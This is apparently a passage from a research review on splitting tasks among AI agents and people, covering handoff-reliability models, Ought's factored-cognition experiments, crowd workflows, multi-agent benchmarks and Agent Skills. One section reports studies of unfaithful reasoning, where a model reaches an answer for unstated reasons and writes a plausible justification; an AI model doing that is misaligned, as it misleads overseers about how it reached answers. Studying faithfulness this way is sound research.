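| Transactions | One agent throughout | New agent every transaction | New agent every five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 75% | 85% |
| 20 | 57% | 56% | 71% |
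| 50 | 6% | 22% | 41% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 5% | 16% |

If a longer context did no harm, every handoff would only make the work less reliable, and a single agent would always do at least as well. Short benchmark questions probably come close to this case. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage (2026)* found that half of the 14 workflows produced by one automatic design tool merely repeated a prompt three times and combined the answers. Anchan and Sen expect single agents to remain the better choice for longer tasks as models get better at handling long contexts.

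They tested their model on generated ledgers with gpt-oss-20b, a small model from OpenAI. Some entries canceled or released an earlier one and identified it only by number, so the agent had to look up the amount in its context or in the handoff note. The single agent's error rate rose from 2.7% with less than 2,000 tokens in view to 71% with more than 36,000. To estimate the cost of a handoff, they ran the same stretch of a ledger twice, once in the original conversation and once from a note. They then calculated how often a single agent and a chain of five-transaction agents should succeed:

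| Transactions | One agent: predicted | One agent: observed | New agent every five: predicted | New agent every five: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

These figures exclude errors on percentage fees, which are wrong whenever the balance is already wrong. When scored only on the final balance, the split system was still more accurate at all three lengths, with 64% against 49% at 20 transactions and 10% against 0% at 100.

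The predictions are fairly close, but Anchan and Sen chose their method of analysis after the runs were complete. They also estimated the crossover at about 10 transactions, but all their ledgers were longer than that, so they didn't test whether a single agent does better on short ones. Their estimate of how much a handoff reduces reliability was very uncertain too, with an interval that included zero. And although splitting helped with the hard task, the split system still failed on about 90% of the longest ledgers.

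The harm from a long context also depends on its contents. In a separate test, Anchan and Sen put up to about 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text before short arithmetic problems. The same model's arithmetic stayed about 95% correct throughout, but the share of replies missing the required answer line rose from zero to about 25%. A person would still find the answer in most of those replies, but a workflow that passes the answer line to its next step would break.

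### How many findings reach the top

The steps in a ledger form a chain because each depends on the previous balance. Research often looks more like a tree, with many workers who gather facts and send summaries up to an agent that writes the answer. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (Rong He, 2026) models how many of those facts reach that agent.

Suppose the workers at the bottom produce N findings. An agent that reads b items passes on any given one with probability C × b^(−δ), where C is the probability when the agent reads only that item, and δ measures how quickly the probability falls as the agent reads more. If one agent reads all N findings itself, it passes on N × C × N^(−δ) = C × N^(1−δ) of them on average.

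If a middle tier is added, each middle agent reads √N findings and the top agent reads √N summaries. A finding then has to get through two agents, but it is one of fewer items each time. Its chance of getting through both is (C × (√N)^(−δ))^2 = C^2 × N^(−δ). The second pass exactly cancels the benefit of the smaller contexts and adds a second factor of C. With k tiers (k now counts levels of the tree), the expected yield is C^k × N^(1−δ). Since C can't be greater than 1, extra tiers never raise the yield.

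Rong He estimated both constants from 600 records of an AI research agent that searched the web. To estimate δ, he compared links the agent saw after few others with links it saw after many, choosing links that it had a similar number of later chances to use. Across 98,768 links, the agent used a link less often when it had already seen more of them, and the rate of this decline gave δ = 0.34. He estimated C from the 550 searches that returned a single result, which the agent mentioned in its next message 57.1% of the time.

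With these values, one agent that reads 100 findings passes on about 12 of them, a two-tier system about 7, and a three-tier system about 4. Delegation can also fail because workers misunderstand their instructions. Rong He estimated from 1,012 records of agent teams that about one brief in 16 leads to work on the wrong thing. Including these failures lowers the two-tier figure to about 6.

The estimate of C is a weak measure of loss because it counts every omitted search result as a lost finding, even though a good researcher would ignore irrelevant results. The estimate also comes from an agent reading search results, not from one agent summarizing another's report. Rong He acknowledges both problems. The claim that extra tiers lose something is still plausible, but a careful summary of relevant facts might well lose far less than 43%.

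The cancellation also depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose an agent can pass on up to eight items without loss but drops some when given more. A single agent with 64 findings would lose some, whereas eight agents with eight findings each could pass all of them to a ninth. Rong He's general rule is to give each agent as many items as it can summarize with almost no loss.

Extra tiers can protect the top agent's context, which is the only one that lasts for the whole task. An error that enters it is hard to remove. Let ε be the chance that an item entering this context is wrong. With k tiers, the top agent reads N^(1/k) items, so its context stays free of errors with probability (1 − ε)^(N^(1/k)). For 100 findings and ε = 2%, this probability is 13% with a single agent and 82% with two tiers.

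Multiplying this probability by the yield, with misunderstood briefs included, gives about 1.6 for a single agent, 5.2 for two tiers and 3.1 for three. Two tiers are best here. The best number of tiers grows very slowly with the size of the task and is still only three for 10,000 findings.

This protection rests on the strong assumption that a summary of 10 findings is no more likely to be wrong than a single finding. If every wrong finding spoiled the summary that contained it, the probability that all ten summaries were correct would be 0.98^100, or 13%, the same as without the middle tier. A middle tier protects the top agent only if the middle agents catch errors or leave them out. Wentworth worried that people in a large tree would instead pass on wrong answers that seemed compelling. Rong He also notes that the formula treats any error as a complete failure, which is too harsh for many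 tasks.

Splitting a task can also save tokens. In records of coding agents, the number of tokens a session processed grew as the number of rounds to the power 1.39, so longer sessions used more tokens per round. On a fixed budget, a two-tier system can therefore gather more findings than a single agent, and Rong He calculates that it delivers more of them once the number of findings reaches about 403.

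Few coding sessions are that large. Half of the sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had 22 or fewer tool results. Agents delegated work in 7.8% of 7,244 sessions, usually near the start, and were no more likely to delegate as their contexts filled up. Rong He's model estimated that 0.7% to 11.3% of sessions were worth splitting, depending on which estimates he used as inputs, so its match with actual practice isn't strong evidence for the model.

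### Fitting the models together

Anchan and Sen's split systems do better on long tasks, while Rong He's extra tiers always lose findings. Both results can be right because the tasks differ in how much information agents must pass on. However long a ledger is, the next agent needs only the balance and a few recent entries, so most of the text can be dropped at each handoff without harm. In Rong He's tree, every finding is supposed to reach the top, so dividing the findings among several agents only moves the crowding into the summaries.

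MAKER is an extreme case of the tradeoff between step errors and handoff losses. Anchan and Sen calculate that for a million steps, the error rate after voting and the loss per handoff each have to be around one in a million or less. Voting can correct errors, but it can't restore information that a handoff dropped. MAKER avoids that loss by passing on the position of every disk. When handoffs lose almost nothing, the smallest possible steps are also best under Anchan and Sen's formula, and Meyerson and colleagues chose steps of that size. When handoffs lose a lot, each agent should do more before it stops.

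Whether to split a task depends mainly on how briefly one step can pass on everything the next step needs. Ought's question about whether a paragraph mentions a placebo is a good candidate for a separate step, because it only has to pass on a yes or no and perhaps a supporting phrase. Summarizing everything important in a paper is a poor candidate, because what counts as important depends on what later steps will need.

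The models also suggest that a second agent isn't always necessary. Anchan and Sen point out that a single agent gets much the same benefit if it summarizes its own progress and then clears its context, though it still loses whatever the summary leaves out.

### Why open-ended reasoning is harder

Meyerson and colleagues distinguish execution (following a plan) from insight (coming up with one). Their million-step run tested only execution. In a smaller experiment, copies of the model proposed ways to split multiplication problems, and other copies voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the model solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This result is encouraging, but people have known how to split multiplication for centuries. When nobody knows how to split a question, voting can't add a subquestion that is missing from every proposal.

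Answers are also harder to match. Two moves in a puzzle are either the same or different, whereas two good summaries of a paper may have almost no sentences in common. Another model can judge whether the summaries mean the same thing, but its mistakes then affect the vote.

On contested or unfamiliar questions, the most common answer may be wrong. Copies of one model have the same training, so they are likely to share misconceptions, and a large majority can make a mistake look like a settled fact. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents (2026)* gives a mathematical theory of how agents can check each other's work, but it explicitly excludes debates in which agents are persuasive and sometimes confidently wrong. Much open-ended reasoning is more like those debates than like solving a puzzle.

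Handoffs are also harder to design in research. Anchan and Sen wrote the rules for their ledgers, so they knew that an entry never referred back more than 12 transactions and could tell each agent to list the last 12 in its note. In research, as Byrnes objected, people often don't know which details to pass on. A missing detail may do no harm for a long time and then ruin the conclusion, so these omissions don't add a steady 2% loss at every handoff.

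All of these formulas take error rates as inputs. Meyerson and colleagues could measure their error rates because they knew the right move at every step. For a step like judging whether a comparison is fair, someone first has to write reference answers, and experts may disagree about them.

The product rule can also underestimate the reliability of open-ended work, because some arguments are stable in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' sense. A review of 40 trials may reach the correct conclusion even if the reviewer misreads one of them. But the number of trials wouldn't protect the conclusion if every reading relied on the same mistaken definition of a placebo.

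## Experiments on splitting tasks among people and among language models

Ought first tested factored cognition on people, because the language models of 2018 couldn't do the small steps reliably. It wanted to know whether participants could solve a problem together when each saw only a little of it. Later experiments gave the steps to language models, so researchers could check whether a single model with the same budget would have done as well.

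### Relays of programmers

In relay programming, a group of people takes turns working on a programming puzzle. Each person gets about ten minutes, and the next person has only the notes and code that others left behind. Ought used puzzles in the style of Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming problems. The task in one Project Euler puzzle is to find the smallest cube for which exactly five arrangements of the digits are cubes. The digits of 41,063,625, for example, have three such arrangements, which are 345 cubed (the number itself), 384 cubed and 405 cubed.

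A good programmer could probably solve this problem in an afternoon, but might not get far in ten minutes. The key idea is that two cubes have the same digits exactly when their sorted digits match. Anyone who sees this can pass it on in one sentence. Until someone sees it, participants have to explain half-finished ideas and failed attempts, and the next participants spend part of their short turns reading these explanations.

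Ought built a small web app, Relay, for trials in which people take turns. Its other app, Mosaic, assumed a particular way of dividing the thinking among people, and Ought (2018) wanted a simpler tool for exploring alternatives. Mosaic limited how many characters of text could enter or leave each workspace. It also had "oracles", participants with full background information and no time limit. They answered the subquestions that would reveal least about whether splitting tasks works, so that the other participants could work on the more interesting ones.

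*Solving Math Problems by Relay* describes a similar trial with mathematics problems. Its organizers wanted a sense of how difficult this kind of collaboration is and which experiments to run next. If groups found it easy, the organizers thought they might hold team competitions to find the best strategies.

Wentworth counted Ought's experiments with people against factored cognition. Defenders can answer that a few people taking short turns are a tiny version of the system Ought envisioned, which would use much larger trees of subquestions, reuse earlier answers and eventually let machines decide how to split tasks. That reply is fair, but if failures in small trials don't count against the hypothesis, the trials barely test it, and Ought needed successes to make it credible.

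### Judging an argument one step at a time

In January 2020, Ought published a larger experiment, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. It tested whether people can tell a good argument from a bad one when each person judges only one step.

An expert on Ought's staff read a randomly chosen film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." Some claims were true and others false, and the expert had to be at least 90% sure which. Either way, the expert argued for the claim, using quotes from the review. A second expert picked quotes that undermined the argument.

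Each claim came in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw the claim alone, and at depth 1 they also saw quotes for and against it. At depth 2, the argument had subclaims. Some judges decided whether the quotes supported one subclaim, while others decided whether the main claim would hold if all the subclaims were true. The judges never saw the whole review. Ought accepted a claim only if every step seemed likely to be valid.

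The main analysis covers 2,722 judgments of 49 claims, 24 true and 25 false. At least four people judged each step, and the average depth-2 argument had 4.2 steps. At depth 0, the judges' median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims. When they had to choose between true and false, they judged 20 of 51 claims correctly, so they evidently couldn't tell whether a claim was true from the claim alone.

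Ought still had to decide how to combine the judges' estimates for a step and how high the result had to be. It chose these settings separately for each depth after seeing the data. The aim was to accept as many true claims as possible while making sure that more than 80% of the accepted claims were true:

| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
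| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

(The counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51 claims rather than 49.) Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 51%, so the arguments helped somewhat. At depth 2, the judges rejected nearly all the false claims but also more than half of the true ones.

Even this result depends heavily on the settings. Accuracy at depth 2 was highest with nearly the lowest estimate for each step and a threshold of only 23%. It fell to 55% with the median estimate and a threshold of 75%. Judges disagreed widely about the same steps, and Ought called the method brittle. The difference between depths 1 and 2 was also too small to show that adding subclaims helped, although some depth-2 judges saw more text.

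Ought examined the errors under a more ordinary setting, which accepted 9 false claims and rejected 12 true ones. For 8 of the 9 false claims, the judges overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and a supporting quote described the activists as "rich kids angry at their parents". The reviewer meant immature adults. Several remarks in the review made this clear, including one that a member of the group had finished college. But the rebutter could only quote the review, not write "these people are adults", and the remarks were hard to fit into a short rebuttal.

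Many of the steps were also still hard. In one argument, the subclaims established that a reviewer was glad a film was reaching audiences despite a ban in China. The main claim was that the reviewer was glad the film's political message was spreading, but the reviewer cared about its artistic treatment of history. A judge had to notice that no subclaim covered this difference.

Half of the 12 wrongly rejected claims had evidence that was too indirect or ambiguous for a small tree. For example, a reviewer can give a good impression of a film by describing its scenes for a paragraph, without praising it in any single sentence. The experts' mistakes in writing claims or choosing evidence also contributed substantially to 8 of the 12 errors.

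The experiment was a fairly easy test of splitting. Ought's staff knew its purpose and wrote claims that they expected to suit depth-2 arguments, and an Ebert review is only about a page long. Some participants also judged several steps of the same argument, although Ought excluded judgments from those who said this had influenced them. Ought hoped to extend the experiments to deeper trees and eventually to whole collections of books, but even with a one-page text, information that a single reader would have noticed was getting lost between steps.

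### Crowd work with a fixed workflow

Other researchers had more success splitting narrower tasks among strangers. In *Soylent* (2010), Bernstein, Little and colleagues described a word processor that sent text to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers shortened passages, corrected errors and carried out other editing requests.

Bernstein and colleagues found that some workers did as little as possible, while others made changes nobody had asked for. A worker asked to fix a paragraph might correct one obvious typo and stop. The researchers therefore split the job into three steps, a workflow they called Find-Fix-Verify. One group marked places that needed work, and the system kept those that enough workers agreed on. A second group rewrote only those places, and a third voted on the rewrites.

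Workers using Find-Fix-Verify cut texts to about 85% of their original length on average. In a proofreading test they caught about two thirds of the errors, compared with about 30% for Microsoft Word's checker. Splitting the task works well because each worker needs little context. Someone rewriting a wordy sentence usually needs only that sentence and its paragraph, and voters can compare the old version with the new one.

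Retelny, Bernstein and Valentine (2017), in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, studied 22 workers in six online teams that used workflows to build web applications. The workflows helped people see who was supposed to do what, but they often kept teams from changing the plan when the work revealed a problem with it. Retelny and colleagues concluded that complex work needs open-ended adaptation and that this may be a basic limit of fixed workflows.

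These case studies suggest that a split can be sensible at the start and become wrong as the workers learn more, but they don't show how often a fixed workflow causes trouble. Soylent's designers could settle the steps in advance because fixing one sentence rarely changes how the next should be fixed.

### Finding the step that fails

When Ought turned to language models, it no longer had to get the split right at the first attempt. *Iterated Decomposition*, published in January 2023, describes a loop in which a developer keeps improving a workflow:

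1. Start with a minimal split, such as finding the most relevant part of a paper and then answering from it.
2. Run it on test cases that have a gold standard.
3. Score the answers.
4. Look at what went into and came out of each subtask to find where the failures began.
5. Improve the failing subtask by splitting it further, giving it more context or rewording its instructions.

The developer repeats steps 2 to 5 until the workflow is good enough or time or money runs out. Reppert and colleagues built a debugger, the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), mainly for step 4. It records every call in a program, including the exact text sent to the model and the model's reply. A run can involve thousands of calls. Developers can open the tree of calls at any point, or list all the calls to one subtask and compare them.

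The loop produced the placebo program, which was 98% accurate at telling whether a trial had a placebo. The team then used the same loop on the harder question of what the placebo consisted of. The original method described it correctly in 25% of 20 trials. ICE helped the developers see that the details were often scattered across a paper, so the new version ranked the paragraphs and answered from several of the best, which raised accuracy to 65%. The keyword rule that had been 94% accurate on the yes-or-no question was only 10% accurate on this one.

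The developers noticed that they checked whether any group in a trial was a placebo group, so they added a branch to the placebo program that had the model do the same. The branch also asked whether participants could have told which group they were in. Whenever the model found a likely placebo group, it concluded that participants might have been able to tell, so it reported that the answer was unclear. The branch added almost nothing to the program's accuracy, even though the same check can help a careful human reader.

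The team's next task was to list the experiments in a paper, list the groups in each, and describe how well each group adhered to its treatment. The original method used only the highest-ranked paragraph. When the developers selected the right paragraphs by hand, its accuracy on adherence rose from 53% to 77%, so most of the problem was choosing the text.

To fix this, they gave the model each paragraph with the question and ranked the paragraphs by the probability the model assigned to the reply "The answer to the question is not mentioned in the excerpt". A low probability meant that the paragraph was probably relevant. The search step then found 76% of the relevant paragraphs, up from 9%, partly because it could now choose more than one.

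The remaining errors were often answers without enough detail, such as "compliance was good" where the paper also gave a figure. Adding worked examples by an expert to the prompt for the answering step helped a good deal. Several other sensible additions didn't:

| Version | Experiments | Groups | Adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 40% | 55% | 53% |
| New paragraph selection | 55% | 78% | 61% |
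| New selection, then a step to remove surplus paragraphs | 60% | 70% | 54% |
| New selection with worked examples | 65% | 72% | 55% |
| New selection with worked examples, then removal of surplus | 55% | 56% | 58% |
| New selection, then a step to add missing background to paragraphs | 65% | 75% | 54% |
| New selection, then answering with worked examples | 70% | 86% | 70% |

The adherence scores cover 135 groups, and the other two columns cover 50 cases each. Every version with an extra step or with examples in the selection step scored lower on adherence than the new selection alone. For example, rewriting a paragraph to include its background introduced noise into passages that were already clear.

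The original method is also a weak baseline for adherence. Papers gave information about adherence for only 56 of the 135 groups, so a program that always answered "not mentioned" would have been right about 59% of the time. That is better than most of the new versions and the original method, which scored 53%. The best version, at 70%, beat the original method by 17 points but would have beaten this program by only about 11.

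The version with worked examples in the answering step was also the one that did so well on QASPER, a collection of questions about language-processing papers. The four methods that Reppert and colleagues tried on QASPER ranked in the same order as on adherence. This makes it less likely that the best of the seven versions on the medical papers won just by luck.

They thought the splits helped mostly because they let the model use a long text more effectively. The 2022 model could take in only a few thousand words at a time. Current models can read a whole paper at once, so the same splits would probably help them less. The method of finding the failing step is likely to remain useful for longer than the workflows it produced.

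### Combining answers within one model

A language model may contain every fact it needs to answer a question and still fail to combine them. Reppert and colleagues reviewed an earlier study of this problem, *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022), by Press, Zhang and colleagues. It concerns questions like "What is the calling code of the birthplace of Frida Kahlo?" To answer this, a model has to combine the facts that Kahlo was born in Mexico and that Mexico's calling code is +52.

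Press and colleagues found that when a model correctly answered both parts of a question separately, it still got the combined question wrong about 40% of the time. This share is called the compositionality gap. Larger versions of GPT-3 answered more single-fact questions correctly, but their ability to combine facts improved more slowly, so the gap didn't shrink.

Letting the model write out its reasoning narrowed the gap, and having it ask and answer its own follow-up questions narrowed it further. The model split the questions successfully, but their structure was obvious, and it kept all the answers in one context, so it didn't have to pass information to another worker. These results support writing down intermediate steps more than they support giving each step to a different worker.

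Using separate workers can also make it more likely that the written reasoning is the real basis for an answer. A model may settle on an answer for some other reason and then write a plausible argument for it. Researchers call stated reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer.

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared ordinary step-by-step reasoning with two ways of splitting a question into subquestions. In one, the model wrote and answered the subquestions in a single context. In the other, called factored decomposition, it answered each subquestion in a separate context and then used the answers to reply to the original question.

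The researchers measured faithfulness by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake, then checking whether the final answer changed. If the answer stays the same when the reasoning is altered, it probably didn't depend much on that reasoning. They also gave the model misleading hints, such as examples whose correct option was always A, to see how much these swayed the answer without appearing in the reasoning. Factored decomposition was much more faithful than ordinary step-by-step reasoning on these tests, but somewhat less accurate.

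This supports Ought's case for visible steps. Reppert and colleagues had similarly argued, in more general terms, that if one model call produces some reasoning and a second call produces an answer from that reasoning alone, the reasoning must have contributed to the answer. This guarantee is weaker if the second call also includes the original question and the model could answer it directly. So a user may have a good reason to split a task even when a single model would score slightly higher.

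### One agent or several on the same budget

Teams of agents often use far more computation than a single agent, and extra computation alone can raise accuracy. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning Under Equal Thinking*, Tran and Kiela (2026) compared teams with single agents under the same limit on thinking tokens, which a model generates as it reasons before answering.

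They begin with a short mathematical argument. Suppose one agent has the full context C and writes a message M, from which another agent has to answer. A single agent with C could write the same message and then answer exactly as the second agent would. Its lowest achievable error rate therefore can't be higher:

P_e(C) ≤ P_e(M)

This is an application of the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory that processing data can't add information about its source. The argument applies to the best possible use of a context, which real models fall short of. A good summary may help a model that gets confused by its context. Anchan and Sen built their model of handoffs around this exception.

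Tran and Kiela tested four models on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. One agent received the whole thinking budget, while five kinds of team had to share it. Two of these split the question into subtasks, which agents worked on either in sequence or in parallel. In the others, several agents considered the whole question and then debated, took on different roles or submitted rival answers. The average accuracies for some of these were:

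| Thinking budget | One agent | Subtasks in sequence | Subtasks in parallel | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 tokens | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 tokens | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.0% |

With only 100 tokens, no system produced useful reasoning. At 500 tokens and above, the single agent had the highest average, but with large budgets, debate and the other teams that considered the whole question scored nearly as high. The teams that split the question stayed a few points behind, so splitting did worse here than having several agents try the whole question.

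In an exception to the averages, debate often beat the ordinary single agent when both used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder set of questions. Gemini also reports its thinking only approximately, and the single agent often appeared to use much less of its budget than a team did. Prompting it to think longer removed part of the difference.

Tran and Kiela also examined 1,175 of the harder questions with a smaller Gemini model. Only the single agent was right on 124 of them, and only the team that worked through subtasks in sequence was right on another 72. The team's reasoning covered about twice as many people, places and other entities. This sometimes led to an answer that was absent from the single agent's reasoning, but the team often drifted away from the question. In 23 of the 124 cases, the team mentioned the correct answer in its reasoning and then dropped it.

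When Tran and Kiela replaced 30% of the tokens in the agents' text at random, the single agent still did better than the team, but when they replaced 70%, the team did better. Text is rarely that corrupted in an ordinary research task. Adding irrelevant sentences didn't put the team ahead. But all these questions were text-only, and the agents had no tools for finding new information.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, studied work that does need tools. They ran 260 combinations of models, tasks and team designs, with the same tools and prompts and a matched limit on the number of working rounds. The single agent competed with four kinds of team: workers who never communicated, workers under an orchestrator, workers who debated with each other, and a mixture of the last two. The table gives the single agent's average success rate and how much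 the best and worst team designs changed it, in relative terms:

| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks with many tools | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Tasks in a computer terminal | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in a Minecraft-style game | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

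The average change across all tasks and designs was −0.3%, but this average is almost no guide to any particular task. The records of individual runs are more informative. To craft a diorite wall in the game, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. For the same task, an orchestrator assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. The first two jobs were unnecessary because the lookup took a single step and every agent could already see the inventory, and the team used its limited budget on messages.

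In financial analysis, a single agent searched for news, then looked through company filings, and ran out of rounds before it had gathered enough information. The orchestrator had one agent read the news, another read the filings and a third assess the effect on the company's operations. These jobs hardly depended on each other, and each brought in new information. This explains how a team can do so much better than a single agent despite Tran and Kiela's theorem. The theorem compares agents that start with the same information, whereas the difficulty here was collecting it.

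Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to predict which design would do best. It picked the right one for 87% of the combinations they held back, compared with 20% for a random choice. They derived a rule from it that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. This rule is rough, because their own table shows that debating teams did slightly better than a single agent on the office tasks, where the single agent was far above 45%, and that no team gained much on the terminal tasks, where it was below. The statistical model explained only about 37% of the variation in performance on new combinations, and the software and terminal tests used just 20 problems each.

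Whether the parts of a task depend on each other matters more than how complex the task is. The game and the financial task were about equally complex by Kim and colleagues' measure, yet teams did very badly on the game and very well on the financial task. Checking also seems to matter, because the worst design on several tasks was the team whose members never communicated and whose answers were just joined together at the end.

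### An expert's split against automated ones

If the right split depends on the task, a program might be able to find it. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* tests six systems that automatically design teams of agents. It compares them with a single agent that answers each question five times and takes the most common answer. The single agent usually matched or beat the six systems on science questions, software problems and web research, often at a tenth of the cost or less. The main exception was a set of very hard mathematics problems, where some of the systems raised the accuracy of the strongest models by several points.

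The automated teams often made little use of their elaborate designs. In one system, agents with GPT-5 agreed immediately in more than 90% of cases, so they had nothing to discuss. Giving them expert roles, such as physicist or chemist, worked no better than calling them all assistants. Another system generated new designs over five rounds and had a model choose the best answer, but the model tended to choose one of the first few.

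Ordinary benchmark problems might not be worth splitting, so the researchers wrote 588 problems that suit a team. Each contains 30 days of share prices for several companies and the trades of two to six investors. A typical problem asks which investor could have been the first to reach a 1% profit by buying back a share at the right time. An agent has to find each investor's trades and prices, calculate the profit so far, work out the price that would reach the target, and look for days with such a price. The investors don't affect each other, so different agents can handle them separately.

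GPT-5 alone got 57.0% of these problems right. The best automated system raised accuracy by 6 points at 1.9 times the cost, while two others lowered it to 34% and 20%. Splitting the task in a way the researchers designed themselves raised accuracy to 96.5%. This cost about $555, compared with $478 for GPT-5 alone and more than $9,000 for the most expensive automated system.

In the expert's design, one agent first turns the question into a structured list of investors, targets and criteria. For each investor, another agent finds the relevant dates and prices, and a third does the calculations using only those extracts. An ordinary Python program assigns the subtasks and compares the investors at the end, so no language model has to manage the team or keep track of several investors at once.

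This is the strongest recent result in favor of splitting, but the team used a Python program for the last step, while the single agent had to do everything in text. The comparison can't separate the benefit of small contexts from the benefit of exact code. The researchers also wrote the program that generated the problems and their answers, so they knew the necessary steps before they designed the team, which is rarely true of someone with a new research question.

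The same split did much less for weaker models. Accuracy rose from 26.1% to 36.1% for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and from 22.1% to 22.6% for the older GPT-4o. GPT-4o still made mistakes in finding prices and doing the arithmetic. A good workflow can keep a model from losing track of the task, but the model still has to be able to do each step.

### Who has to design the split?

The best results so far came from people who knew the task well and could check the steps. Soylent's designers studied how workers cut corners, Reppert and colleagues read the failed cases, and the researchers with the share prices had built the problems themselves. But expertise in the subject wasn't enough. Ought's experts had read the reviews and still built arguments that misled the judges, and the placebo developers copied a step from their own reasoning that didn't help the model.

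Testing seems at least as important as insight. Some of the automated systems tested many designs on problems with known answers, much as Reppert and colleagues did. But they mostly compared the scores of complete designs, whereas a developer using ICE could see that the search step had missed a paragraph. This may be one reason the automated search kept producing variations on asking the same question several times. The systems relied on outcome supervision to design step-by-step methods, whose main attraction was that people could supervise the process.

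Reppert and colleagues expected models to eventually take over designing how tasks are split, including diagnosing errors. The comparisons with automated teams used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may be considerably better at finding a useful split. A model that can read the record of a failed run could also work more like a developer than those systems did. It would still need reliable answers to test its designs against, and for many questions a person has to provide them.

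The most helpful change in the adherence experiment was to add worked examples, each with a question, a passage and an expert's answer. Users may find it easier to provide such examples than to write a procedure. The experts didn't have to explain how they had reached their answers or know anything about how the model worked. When the plan has to change during the work, as it did for Retelny and colleagues' web developers, examples prepared in advance won't be enough, and someone who understands the goal has to be able to revise the steps.

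## Tests of reusable written procedures for AI agents

Someone who knows how to do a task well can write down the procedure once for many agents to use. Since late 2025, people have mostly shared such procedures as skills. Anthropic introduced its Agent Skills format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December. OpenAI's and Google's coding agents can also use it. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* compares writing a skill to writing an onboarding guide for a new employee.

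### What a skill contains

A skill is a folder with a file called SKILL.md. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires the file to begin with a name and a description of what the skill does and when to use it. The instructions follow in ordinary text, in any structure. The folder can also hold reference documents, templates and scripts for the agent to run.

The programmer Simon Willison found the standard "quite heavily under-specified" (Willison (2025), in *Agent Skills*). Unlike Ought's building blocks, a skill doesn't need a stated input, a stated output or a gold standard, so it can be anything from a tested procedure to a page of loose advice.

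An agent may have hundreds of skills available, too many to keep in its context, so at startup it loads only their names and descriptions, which take about 100 tokens per skill. If a task seems to match a description, the agent reads the rest of that skill's SKILL.md file, which should be under 5,000 tokens. It opens the skill's other files only when it needs them. For example, Anthropic's skill for PDF documents has a separate file of instructions for filling in forms and a script that lists a form's fields, which the agent can run without reading the script or the PDF.

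*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes skills from other ways of helping an agent. A skill explains how to do a class of tasks, and it works with different models. A prompt usually has no attached files, and the user has to supply it again for the next task. A tool performs an operation, such as a search, but its documentation doesn't explain how to review a literature with it. A retrieved document mostly supplies facts. The boundaries are loose, since an answer on a programming forum can contain both facts and a procedure.

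A skill for judging whether a trial was blinded might look like this:

```
---
name: trial-blinding
description: Judges who in a clinical trial knew which treatment
  each participant received. Use when assessing risk of bias or
  when the user asks whether a study was blinded or double-blind.
---
1. Run scripts/split_paragraphs.py to number the paragraphs.
2. Check each paragraph for placebos, sham procedures, labeling,
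   or statements about who knew the assignments.
3. Answer separately for participants, for staff who gave the
   treatment, and for staff who measured the results: blind,
   not blind, or not stated. Quote the evidence.
4. Don't rely on the phrase "double-blind" alone. Authors use it
   for different combinations of people.
5. If two paragraphs conflict, report both.
```

If the study isn't a trial, stop and tell the user.
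For surgery, read references/sham-procedures.md.
```

The agent sees only the name and description until a question about blinding comes up. If the description is too vague, such as "Helps with trials", the agent might not read the instructions.

The instructions are also less binding than a program. Ought's placebo program applied its question to every paragraph because its code required it, but an agent that reads step 2 may skim the paper instead. An author can prevent this by having the script ask a model about each paragraph in turn, so that the skill contains a fixed workflow.

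### The same task with and without a skill

SkillsBench measures how much skills help by giving agents the same tasks with and without them. Its June 2026 version has 87 tasks in areas such as software engineering, finance and industrial control. All but six would take a specialist at least an hour. A program checks each result, and a run passes only if it meets every requirement. The organizers rejected tasks whose skills gave away the answer, and they never named the skill to use in the task instructions.

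Li and colleagues tested 18 configurations, each a model together with the software that runs it as an agent. Every configuration tried each task three times with skills and three times without. These are some of the pass rates:

| Configuration | Without skills | With skills | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in OpenHands | 51.5% | 67.3% | 15.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.8 |
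| GLM 5.1 in OpenHands | 32.7% | 58.4% | 25.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenHands | 45.7% | 54.1% | 8.4 |
| MiniMax M2.7 in OpenHands | 18.1% | 34.9% | 16.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in OpenHands | 16.0% | 20.1% | 4.1 |
| Average of all 18 | 33.9% | 50.5% | 16.6 |

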